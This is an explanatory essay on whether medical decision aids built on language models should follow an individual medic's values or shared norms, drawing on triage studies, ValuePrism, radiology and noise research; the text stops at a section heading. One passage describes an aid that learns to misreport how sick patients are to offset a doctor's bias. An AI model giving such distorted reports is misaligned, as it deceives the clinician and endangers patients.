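# Should a decision aid follow its user's own values or shared norms?

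## What does it mean to align a decision aid to one person?

A decision aid is software that recommends a choice to a person or makes it for them. Transplant centres, for example, use algorithms to help decide who gets a kidney first. Most aids give every user the same answer to the same case. Some researchers now build aids that answer as one person would, often by adjusting a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Personalization means adjusting an aid so that its output matches one person's choices, stated values or habits.

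Researchers are trying this out in medical triage, the sorting of patients when there are too few staff or supplies to treat everyone at once. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sets a language model to decide according to a chosen value. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work under its In the Moment program. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, and the medic has to choose whom to treat.

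The researchers gave the same case to Mistral 7B, a small open model, under two sets of instructions. In one set, they asked for an answer grounded in medical knowledge, and the model treated the thief first because he was worse hurt. In the other, they told the model to put a high emphasis on moral deservingness by favouring patients who were hurt while helping others or were blameless for their injuries, and if need be by holding resources back from people hurt while doing wrong. The model then treated the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

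Ravichandran and colleagues call moral desert an attribute, meaning a measurable tendency in someone's decisions. It is the weight a person gives to a patient's merit or blame. They took their six attributes and their triage scenarios from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), for which cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios where experts might well disagree. A model set to high moral desert therefore scores a point for treating the bystander, and a model set to low moral desert scores a point for treating the thief. The score measures how well the model follows the setting, not whether the setting was a good one, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked their results to clinical outcomes.

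The operator is the person who uses the aid and answers for the decision, in this case the medic. (AI companies use the same word for a business that deploys a model.) The affected person is whoever bears the result. The thief and the bystander are both affected persons, and neither picked the medic or her values. That makes triage harder than the situation that writers on AI alignment often start from. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out the possible goals of alignment mainly for one person with one machine, where the user stands to gain or lose by her own instructions. In triage, the results of the medic's instructions fall mostly on other people.

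### What a single choice can express

Suppose a human medic, faced with the same two patients, goes to the bystander first. An aid meant to decide as she does has to capture her reason, which can't be inferred from the choice alone. She may think that people who get hurt protecting others have a stronger claim to help, which is a value, a view about what matters. She may instead think that the bystander is bleeding internally and will die sooner, which is a belief about the facts and could be false. Or she may have meant to go to the thief and knelt beside the wrong patient in the dark, in which case her choice was a slip.

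Medicine already has words for part of this. Ferner and Aronson, in *Clarification of terminology in medication errors*, define mistakes as errors in planning an action and slips as errors in carrying it out. A medic who acts on a wrong diagnosis therefore makes a mistake. Under the psychologist James Reason's definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course teaches, an error in carrying out a plan is a slip whether or not the plan was good. So a medic with appalling priorities can also slip, and treat the right patient by accident. Neither scheme covers values, because holding a value is not a failure to carry anything out.

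Values, beliefs and slips also respond differently to correction. If a belief drove the medic's choice, a scan that rules out internal bleeding should change her mind. If she slipped, pointing at the other patient is enough. If she holds that the bystander deserves to go first, neither will change her mind, and a colleague who disagrees will have to argue with her about who deserves priority.

Records of past decisions seldom include the reasons for them. If a medic puts the bystander first today and the thief first next week, on the same facts, she shows occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgments of the same case from one time to another. If for years she has put blameworthy patients lower in the queue than her colleagues do, she has a stable pattern, a lasting difference from her colleagues in how she treats some kinds of case. A stable pattern can come from a value or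 from a false belief, such as the belief that drunk patients exaggerate their pain. If it comes from a false belief, it is a systematic bias, an error that goes in the same direction every time. A log of her decisions may look exactly the same whether the cause is a value or a false belief.

Prejudice is a hard case for aligning a decision aid to one person's values. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, imagine a doctor who prioritizes the health of patients of one sex. She might do this without noticing, or because she wrongly thinks those patients are sicker. But she might also believe that their health matters more. In that case she has made no error by her own standards, and any objection has to rest on something other than her own views.

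### Norms that bind every operator

Shared norms can supply that objection. These are standards that bind every operator in a role, and they come from law, a profession, an institution or broad moral agreement. Article 12 of the *1949 Geneva Convention I*, the treaty that protects wounded and sick soldiers, sets an explicit norm for triage in war by letting "only urgent medical reasons" determine who gets treated first. The instructions in ALIGN place the model in a military medical setting, so wherever the treaty applies, the high-merit version tells the model to do something the treaty forbids.

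The Convention does not cover a thief and a passer-by on an ordinary street. For medicine more generally, the World Medical Association (2023) holds that triage must rest principally on factors that the medical community determines and that bear directly on a person's health status. This is hard to reconcile with treating the thief last, but "principally" is weaker than "only" and might allow merit to break a tie.

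A floor is a set of shared norms that personalization may not override. An aid with the Article 12 rule as its floor would put the thief first for every operator, but it could still vary by operator on other matters. In another scenario from Hu and colleagues, six casualties reach a field hospital where the medic has one inexperienced assistant. She can treat three herself, with a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. The choice doesn't depend on any casualty's merit, and two conscientious medics with different attitudes to risk could choose differently without breaking the rule. People disagree about whether an aid should have a floor at all.

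Some operators would run into a floor far more often than others. A moral outlier is a person whose value priorities lie far outside the range found among peers, whether for worse or for better. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, offer a way to measure this, which they apply to language models. From choices in 50 clinical dilemmas, they estimate how much weight a decision-maker gives to a patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm and justice. They flag a model as an outlier if its weights lie further from the physicians' pooled weights than almost any single physician's do. Because this measures only distance, an outlier could be a medic who would let thieves bleed when decent colleagues would not, or one who refuses to put rich patients first in a hospital where everyone else does.

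### What the operator does, says, or would endorse

Even for an operator with ordinary values, the builders of a decision aid could try to match what she does, what she says she values, or what she would endorse on reflection.

A person's past choices, stated rule and considered view can differ, as the triage case shows. Suppose a medic's record shows that she treats blameless patients ahead of blameworthy ones with worse injuries. When a colleague asks, she says that severity alone should decide. After reflecting on her own figures, she decides that severity should come first, with merit breaking ties between equal injuries. An aid that copies her record would send her to the bystander, while one that follows either her stated rule or her considered view would send her to the thief, whose injuries are worse.

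A different case from Hu and colleagues would separate the stated rule from the considered view. An armed robber and the clerk he shot are in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for one. Severity alone gives no answer there, while the tie-breaker favours the clerk. (In the original the crew has already begun loading the robber, and has only the police's word for who shot whom, so values and beliefs are tangled up in this one too.)

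Behaviour has the advantage of being observable. Economists call the preferences inferred from it revealed preferences, and Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely on them too heavily. Many different sets of aims fit the same behaviour. Emergencies are rare, so behaviour provides the least evidence about the highest-stakes decisions. People also choose badly, and some want to see others harmed. A brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, IEAI (2026), adds that preferences may rest on wrong information or may have adapted to hard circumstances. Similarly, a medic who has worked for years in a clinic with no blood supply may have stopped trying to save patients who need transfusions, and she may carry the habit into a hospital with plenty of blood.

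Asking her may not solve the problem, because physicians' stated priorities and their clinical decisions diverge, as Chandak and colleagues note. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) suggests this may be because people are better at naming the considerations that matter than at reporting how much each should weigh when they conflict. The thief case depends entirely on those weights. The attributes in ALIGN show the same difficulty. ALIGN defines fairness as valuing no patient more because of identity, group or prior actions, but moral desert requires taking prior actions into account. A medic could sincerely say she holds both values, and ALIGN would never have to resolve the conflict because it applies one attribute at a time.

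Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg favour the reflective target. Their example is a kidney surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to look at charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose an aid that learns from the surgeon's judgments in hundreds of constructed conflicts and predicts what the surgeon would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. The surgeon still decides, but if the aid disagrees, the surgeon has a reason to reconsider, or to call the ethics committee if there is time.

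This proposal is attractive because the standard is the surgeon's own. Most people accept that their moral judgments shouldn't rest on ignorance or favouritism. But nobody can observe a well-rested, fully informed version of the surgeon, so the builders have to estimate that version's views, which requires deciding what counts as a distortion. Gabriel's more fundamental objection is that a person can have all the facts, reason flawlessly about how to reach her ends, and still want to harm someone. For example, a medic who despises thieves might despise them just as much when well rested.

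### What to do when operators disagree

A hospital has many medics, and they won't all agree about the thief. Swaminathan and Danks describe two broad ways to handle this disagreement. Builders can merge everyone's values into one system or give each person a separate system.

Merging is close to what developers of language models usually do. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) observes that developers often pool these preferences, so the result may encode a consensus. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the term "value monism" for the underlying assumption that there is a universal set of human preferences that a single reward model can capture. If seven medics in ten would treat the thief first, a merged aid might well give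 that answer to all ten, and it would then contradict the other three in every such case.

Separate systems remove that friction, but the thief's place in the queue then depends on which medic arrives. Swaminathan and Danks mention this problem (different people get different outputs for the same input) and add that there may be too little data on any one person. People's values also shift with time and context, so the aid may not stay aligned with them.

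They also point to a less obvious problem, which arises when an aid adapts to its user but is rewarded in training for an outside result such as accurate diagnosis. Their example is a doctor who enjoys unusual surgery and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. The aid learns to report those patients as less sick because the doctor will adjust upwards, so it adapts closely to her without adopting any of her values.

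*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, rather than individual or pooled preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. For a triage aid, that would presumably include people who might one day need triage.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names three ways a system can serve people with different values, and much of the later literature uses its terms. Overton pluralism means showing all the reasonable answers, so the aid would set out the case for starting with the thief and the case for starting with the bystander. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whichever view someone has chosen, as the model did when its instructions stressed moral merit. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population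 gives it, so if seven medics in ten would start with the thief, the aid gives that answer seven times in ten.

A medic with two injured people to treat has little time to read a survey of reasonable opinions, and an answer picked at random would be worse. Personalized aids therefore depend mostly on steering, which means setting the aid to follow chosen views. Someone has to decide which views an operator may choose. Sorensen and colleagues want systems that people can align to many attributes "within an acceptable range". They suggest that hate speech might fall outside that range, and they admit that drawing the line may be subjective or arbitrary.

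Besides her opinion about thieves, the medic has a certain tolerance for risk and a habit of staying with the patient she started on. She may also be wrong about which head injuries can wait, and dislike people who remind her of the man who once robbed her. An aid fitted to her could reproduce any of these, so aligning it to her requires deciding which ones it should copy.

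## How much do professionals differ, and is the difference due to values, skill or chance?

Whether an aid should copy its operator matters only if operators differ, and the answer depends on why they differ. If two medics disagree because they care about different things, there is a case for giving each an aid fitted to her own values. But if one reads X-rays badly, an aid fitted to her would pass her errors on to her patients.

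Chandak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on clinicians' values. Their test for moral outliers is part of ValuePrism, a set of 50 dilemmas with two possible recommendations each. In one, a physician must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The cases leave little room for compromise or delay and include the wishes of the patient or their representative. Twenty-five physicians from a US panel answered the cases online without seeing one another's answers.

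The physicians disagreed a great deal. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.244.

Some of this disagreement is by design. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones, under rules meant to exclude any dilemma that a clinical guideline would settle, and physicians then rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed. A kappa from these cases therefore can't be used to estimate how much physicians agree in routine practice.

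A low kappa doesn't prove that the disagreement comes from values, either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28, although they used structured criteria and the diagnosis is supposed to be a factual matter. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, but doctors can disagree this much about what is wrong with a patient before they consider treatment.

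### Inferring values from choices

To infer physicians' values from their choices, Chandak and colleagues label each recommendation according to whether it promotes, violates or doesn't affect each of four values: the patient's wishes (autonomy), the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. The physicians never see these labels. Promoting a value scores +1 and violating it scores −1. Holding the psychiatric patient promotes the patient's good and avoids harm, but it violates autonomy and justice. If releasing the patient has the opposite labels, holding scores 2 higher than releasing on the patient's good and avoiding harm, and 2 lower on autonomy and justice.

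The researchers then find the four weights that best fit a physician's answers under this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the physician picks the first recommendation, each d is that recommendation's lead on one value, and each w is the weight she gives that value. In the psychiatric case, a physician with equal weights would be equally likely to choose either recommendation, because the leads cancel out. A physician with a weight of 0.8 on autonomy and 0.2 on each of the others would choose the hold about 23% of the time. The researchers then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. For the 25 physicians pooled, autonomy's share is 43.7%.

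Individual physicians' priorities are much harder to determine. Chandak and colleagues could rule out equal weights for only 11 of the 25. If all 25 weighed the four values equally, the test would wrongly flag about one of them, so at least some of the 11 do weigh the values unequally. The other 14 may weigh them equally, or 50 answers may be too few to show that they don't. The survey already took about an hour, so a builder who wanted a reliable profile of one physician would need much more of that physician's time.

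The labels are uncertain too. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, they agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the originals 70% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a choice involved a value at all, and rarely about whether it promoted or violated that value. Chandak and colleagues had also run the test on 12 language models. When they recalculated the models' value profiles with the new labels, only 6 models kept the same top value and only 2 kept the same order of all four values. A finding that a doctor puts autonomy first may therefore depend on who labelled the cases.

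The formula also has no term for factual beliefs. All the physicians read the same description, but one may think the psychiatric patient will very likely come to harm if released, while another thinks the danger is small. If the first physician chooses the hold for that reason, her answer raises her estimated weight on avoiding harm, although she may care about harm no more than her colleague does. Because each physician answered each case only once, nobody knows how many would have answered differently a week later.

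The language models did answer each case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. It was no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the physicians' range. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) all gave autonomy between 6% and 13%, far below the physicians' 43.7%. These results are for the versions tested, and OpenAI, for one, has since released newer models. As a group, the models varied about as much as the physicians did, but a hospital that uses only one model applies the same priorities to every patient.

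Professionals who agree on most cases can also have different priorities. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare blood sugar records from simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The newer models came closer than the older ones to an expert-designed risk index, but some answers still differed from it on how bad mildly low blood sugar is compared with mildly high. Two doctors could likewise agree about nearly all their patients but have different values, which would show up only when the risks of low and high blood sugar conflict.

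### What happens in real practice

Doctors filling in a survey have no patient in front of them, but differences also appear in actual care. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) conclude in a review that clinicians have differed widely for over fifty years in how they treat the same condition. These differences have persisted through decades of standardization.

Some of the largest differences are in intensive care. Garland and Connors (2007), in *Physicians' influence over decisions to forego life support*, followed 1,363 admissions to one unit in a public teaching hospital. Nine specialists took turns running the unit for two weeks at a time, so the date of admission largely determined which specialist a patient got. In 191 cases, the doctors decided to withhold or withdraw some form of life support. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of such decisions varied 15-fold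 across the nine specialists. The specialist's identity was more strongly related to the decision than the patient's other illnesses or the type of acute illness.

I would not take the 15-fold figure at face value.

With only about 21 decisions per specialist, chance alone would create a gap between the highest and lowest estimates. But chance is very unlikely to explain all of the variation (p = 0.0003).

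Researchers have linked decisions about life support to physicians' age, race, religion, attitude to risk and personality (Wilkinson and Truog, 2013, *The luck of the draw*). Religion may well affect these decisions through values. Age could reflect differences in values, but also in training or in how many similar patients a doctor has seen recover. These links therefore don't show whether doctors who withdraw treatment sooner have different values or different expectations about recovery.

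In cases of severe brain injury, a doctor's values can be hard to separate from her errors. According to *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on uncertain prognoses, one of the strongest predictors of stopping treatment is the physician's view that severe disability is likely, and physicians tend to be too pessimistic. A doctor who stops treatment early may believe that life with a severe disability isn't worth living, or she may overestimate the chance of disability, or both. Her record probably won't show which, because patients usually die once life support stops, so nobody finds out whether her forecast was right.

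Differences in more routine decisions can also do lasting harm. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied about 378,000 patients treated by emergency physicians, and compared frequent with infrequent prescribers of opioids. Within the same hospitals, the infrequent prescribers gave opioids to 7.3% of their patients and the frequent prescribers to 24.1%. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers sorted the physicians by how often they prescribed, but the two groups of patients were similar, including in their diagnoses. Patients who saw a frequent prescriber had 30% higher odds of long-term opioid use. Frequent prescribers may care more about relieving pain, underestimate the risk of dependence, or prescribe out of habit. Whatever the reason, an aid that copied their prescribing would expose patients to the same risk.

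Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, investigated the reasons. They surveyed physicians and older patients across the United States and compared the answers with regional spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Their main analysis covers 985 physicians and 1,516 patients in 74 regions. They asked the physicians how they would treat people with very severe heart failure who were already on the maximum medication and had up to a 50% chance of dying within a year.

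Cutler and colleagues called physicians "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive care than guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care. About 24% were cowboys and 37% were comforters. The regional shares of each group, together with how often physicians called patients back for routine visits, explained roughly 60% of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' preferences explained much less. Money doesn't seem to be the main reason either, as only 9% of the physicians reported responding to their practice's financial incentives.

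Cutler and colleagues estimate that 35% of Medicare's end-of-life spending is associated with physician beliefs that clinical evidence doesn't support. Chandak and colleagues cite this study as a sign that reasonable physicians rank values differently. That reading is generous, because Cutler and colleagues attribute most of the unexplained variation to differing beliefs about whether treatments work. Some physicians in the study, for example, would implant a defibrillator in a patient for whom the American heart associations explicitly recommended against it. If Cutler and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a difference in values is a factual disagreement in which one side is wrong.

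Still, Cutler and colleagues inferred the beliefs from what physicians said they would do. A cowboy might know that the treatment almost never helps but think that any chance is worth taking. Some of the 35% could therefore reflect values, and we can't tell from the survey how much.

### Using outcomes to separate skill from preference

Radiology offers better evidence, because researchers can often find out later who was wrong. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, analysed 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. X-rays there go largely to whichever radiologist is available, so the radiologists get comparable patients. They counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis but came back and received one within ten days.

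The radiologists differed on both measures. Moving a patient from a radiologist who rarely diagnoses pneumonia (at the 10th percentile) to one who often does (at the 90th) would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. A similar move from a radiologist with few misses to one with many would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Economists had mostly attributed such differences to preferences. On that view, all radiologists read X-rays equally well, but some are more cautious and diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence. The cautious radiologists should then miss fewer cases, which researchers can check.

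Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 comparable patients. Anna diagnoses 90 and misses 5. Beth diagnoses 120 and misses 2, so she catches 3 more sick patients than Anna but raises 27 more false alarms. Beth may be just as skilled as Anna and more worried about misses. Carla diagnoses 120 and misses 15, so she catches 10 fewer sick patients than Anna and raises 40 more false alarms. Carla's results are worse than Anna's however one weighs misses against false alarms, so Carla must be less accurate.

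In the real data, the radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more, as Carla does. Differences in caution alone can't produce that result.

Chan and colleagues then estimated skill and preference for the whole group. In their model, a radiologist gets an imperfect signal of whether a patient has pneumonia and diagnoses it if the signal is strong enough. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the patient's true condition, and it ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Preference is how many false alarms a radiologist would accept to avoid one miss. The average was 6.71, which means diagnosing pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 6.71), or about 13%. That cut-off falls only from about 15% at the 10th percentile of preference to about 11% at the 90th. By this estimate, most of the radiologists weigh the two errors fairly similarly.

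To see how much each factor matters, Chan and colleagues simulated radiologists who all had the same skill but kept their different preferences. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. When they equalized preferences and left skill alone, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29%, and the variation in miss rates did not change significantly. (The percentages come from separate simulations, so they needn't add up to 100.)

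Even the 29% does not reflect values alone, because "preference" here covers anything that moves a radiologist away from the best cut-off for her level of skill, including outside incentives and a mistaken idea of her own accuracy. A radiologist who overestimates her skill at reading X-rays would look just like one with unusual values.

Skill also affects how cautious a radiologist should be. Because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a less accurate radiologist should diagnose pneumonia more often, so two radiologists with identical values can have quite different diagnosis rates. In the simulations, forcing the same cut-off on everyone left patients worse off overall. If a personalized aid read X-rays more accurately than its operator but copied how often she diagnoses pneumonia, it would raise false alarms that she would avoid if she were as accurate as the aid.

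### Level, stable pattern and occasion

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation between professionals into three parts, which makes the role of chance easier to see. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another on average. The other two parts are stable patterns and occasion noise.

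Suppose three doctors each rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they favour continuing life support for three patients. A month later they rate the same patients again, having forgotten their first answers.

| | Retired man with pneumonia | Heavy drinker with liver failure | Student with head injury | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 45, then 55 | 75, then 65 | 55, then 65 | 60 |
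| Dr Baker | 45, then 35 | 35, then 45 | 75, then 65 | 50 |
| Dr Clark | 25, then 35 | 45, then 35 | 45, then 55 | 40 |
| Patient's average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Adams's average rating is 10 points above the group's and Clark's is 10 points below it, which is level noise. Baker's average matches the group's, but over her two ratings she puts the drinker 10 points lower than the group does and the student 10 points higher, which is a stable pattern. Adams has the reverse pattern once her generally high ratings are taken into account. Each doctor's rating of a patient also changes by 10 points between the first time and the second, which is occasion noise. In this example, level accounts for 49% of the variance between ratings of the same patient, stable patterns for 33% and occasion noise for 18%.

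Occasion noise can hardly reflect a doctor's values, because she is disagreeing with herself. A model fitted to many of her decisions might average much of it away. Level noise, like stable pattern noise, can come from values or from false beliefs. Adams may think life is almost always worth prolonging, or she may overestimate her patients' chances of survival.

Most studies record each judgment only once, so they can't split the variation this finely. If we had only the first ratings for the drinker, Baker would appear to be about 17 points below the group's average, and we couldn't tell that about 7 of those points came from occasion noise.

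Borgohain and Mariathas studied physicians' disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI. In that test, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether an AI's answer met a given criterion. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in judgments, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to stable patterns and occasion noise together, which they could not separate because no physician judged the same thing twice.

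That overstates the noise, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers, which almost any physician would mark differently. We can roughly correct for this using the rate of disagreement. For pass-or-fail marks, the variance among physicians judging the same thing is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. So disagreements among physicians make up about 60% of the variance, and differences in overall strictness are a very small part of that.

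When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers weren't responsible for it either. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians may have been filling the gaps with different assumptions about the patient, which again has little to do with values. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation, and judging a chatbot's answers is a different task from treating a patient.

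### How much of the variation is values?

Nobody has measured how much of the variation among doctors across medicine is due to values, and the share probably varies a lot by type of decision. For chest X-rays, the 29% reduction in variation from equalizing preferences is a reasonable rough ceiling, because some of it comes from incentives and misplaced confidence. Values probably explain well under a third of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, and almost none of the variation in how often they miss it.

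Values probably account for a larger share of the variation in decisions about life support, possibly most of it, because two doctors can agree on a patient's chances and still disagree about whether to continue. But doctors' forecasts are also least reliable there, and the 15-fold range among the nine specialists in Garland and Connors's unit could come from differences in either values or optimism. ValuePrism doesn't settle the question, because it finds distinct priorities in fewer than half of the physicians even though its cases are meant to bring out values.

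Better data could help show how much of the difference is due to values, skill or chance. Researchers could have the same doctors judge the same cases twice, and ask them for a forecast separately from a decision. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for a large-scale international effort to record what professionals and lay people do in clinical decisions and what they think they should do. For now, if a doctor decides differently from her colleagues, the builder of a decision aid shouldn't assume that her values are the reason.

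## How is an aid fitted to one person, and how close does it get?

Researchers began fitting decision aids to individual medics before they knew why medics differ. Much of this work belongs to In the Moment, the DARPA program that funded ALIGN. DARPA asked for proposals in 2022 because it wanted to find out whether people are more willing to hand a hard decision to an algorithm that decides as they would. It lists four goals for the program: find ways to describe how individuals decide, build virtual-reality tests that recreate some of the pressure of an emergency, make algorithms that can match a person or a group, and develop a theory that predicts when people will delegate.

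DARPA (2023) then assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure the decision-makers, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build algorithms to match them. The work would start with triage in small military units and move on to mass casualties. In April 2025 the program entered a second phase, which according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* extends the work to cybersecurity. Network defenders have to trade off keeping data secret, keeping it intact and keeping systems running. The second phase also calls for algorithms that handle several conflicting attributes at once, and it aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop, so nobody would be there to notice if the aid misjudged what the medic would have done.

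### What the program measures

The program's attributes don't have to be values. According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they can also include how much information an expert needs before she decides. DARPA has no fixed list and wants attributes that predict trust. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested four of them in military medics:

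- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far she favours patients with closer ties to her own unit.
- Personal safety is how far she puts her own safety first when a rescue may be dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has.

Measuring an attribute does not mean endorsing it. A medic with a high affiliation focus may treat a comrade before a stranger with worse wounds, which breaks the Geneva Convention's rule on triage. The program would still measure her affiliation focus, because it may predict which aids she trusts.

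### Describing the person in the prompt

The simplest way to fit a language model to a medic is to describe the medic in the model's instructions, as in the thief case. Hu and colleagues did this for all 62 of their scenarios, using one description for a high level of each attribute and another for a low level.

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they added a vote. They ran the model five times with the description they wanted and five times with the opposite one. Each answer from the first five runs added a point to the option it chose, and each answer from the other five subtracted a point.

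Suppose the aid should match a medic with a high merit focus, but the model leans heavily towards treating the worst injury first. In the thief case, the high-merit description yields three answers for the thief and two for the bystander, so a simple majority would pick the thief. The low-merit description yields five answers for the thief and none for the bystander. Subtracting the low-merit counts from the high-merit counts removes the model's own lean and leaves the effect of the description. The thief scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the bystander 2 − 0 = 2, so the aid recommends the bystander.

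The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for high targets and then for low ones. These are early results on small models.

| Model | No description | Description | Description and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

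The two figures in the first column always add up to 100, because an answer that is right for a high target is wrong for a low one. A model without a description therefore averages 50% whether it has strong leanings or is guessing. Three of the four models improved a lot. Falcon hardly changed, perhaps because it handles such instructions differently.

When there are two options, the vote never gives high-merit and low-merit medics the same advice, except in ties. The same ten answers that pick the bystander for a high-merit medic pick the thief for a low-merit one. Real medics with opposite views on merit would still both choose the thief if he were bleeding to death and the bystander had a sprained wrist. The test can't reveal this problem because its scenarios are designed so that high and low merit call for different choices.

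Newer models have not made descriptions much more effective. Ravichandran and colleagues tried descriptions without the vote on four of them. Average accuracy rose from about 50% to 66% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and to 74–75% for the other three, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Kaleido, a model trained specifically to judge whether an action supports or opposes a value, reached 81–83%. With the largest model, describing people by region, education or income barely improved predictions of their answers in opinion polls (58.6% without the description, 58.8% with it).

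In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) used the description and the vote with GPT-4 and GPT-5. They asked each model to pick one of four insurance plans for each of three invented customers: one who avoids risk, one who embraces it and one in between. Both models were right about 89% of the time. They were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers, so their accuracy for the moderate one must have been around 70%. The researchers found it hard to describe a moderate person without borrowing words from the descriptions of the extremes. This difficulty is a serious limitation if most medics are moderates.

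### Scoring the options and choosing the nearest

A number can express a moderate view more easily than a sentence can. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the language model score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and leave the choice to a formula. For each new case, the program finds five similar cases with known scores and shows them to the model as a guide. It then picks the option whose scores lie closest to the person's profile. With two attributes, the distance is

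distance = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the option's scores and t₁ and t₂ are the person's.

Suppose a drunk soldier crashes a truck, injuring himself and a stranger who was pulling people out of the way. Two medics in the soldier's unit, Lee and Ortiz, both score 0.6 on merit focus, but Lee scores 0.3 on affiliation focus and Ortiz scores 0.8.

| Option | Merit | Affiliation | Distance from Lee | Distance from Ortiz |
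|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the stranger first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The aid sends Lee to the stranger and Ortiz to the soldier. If Ortiz objects, she can check the numbers to see whether the model scored the options badly or her profile is wrong. The aid can reuse the scores for the next medic without running the model again.

But a profile of this kind records how strongly a person leans without recording when. Suppose a medic puts blameless patients first whenever the injuries are equally bad, which is half of her cases, and so scores 0.5 on merit focus. If one option scores 0.9 on merit and the other 0.1, both are 0.4 away from her score, and the formula can't choose between them even though her rule is clear. The stable patterns that set professionals apart are often conditional rules like hers.

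Adams and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chatbot answers, neither of them medical. In one, crowd workers had labelled replies to moral questions by whether they supported values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The method chose the right reply in 55–59% of cases, compared with about 50% for random choice. In the other, which covered qualities such as helpfulness and length, it chose correctly in 68% of cases with a 70-billion-parameter model. These accuracies are much lower than Hu and colleagues', but the task is harder because a target can involve up to six attributes, each at any level from low to high. Both this method and plain descriptions in the prompt did worse as the number of attributes grew. When Adams and colleagues described all five attributes of the second collection in the prompt, the model did no better than chance.

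### Showing the model what the person did

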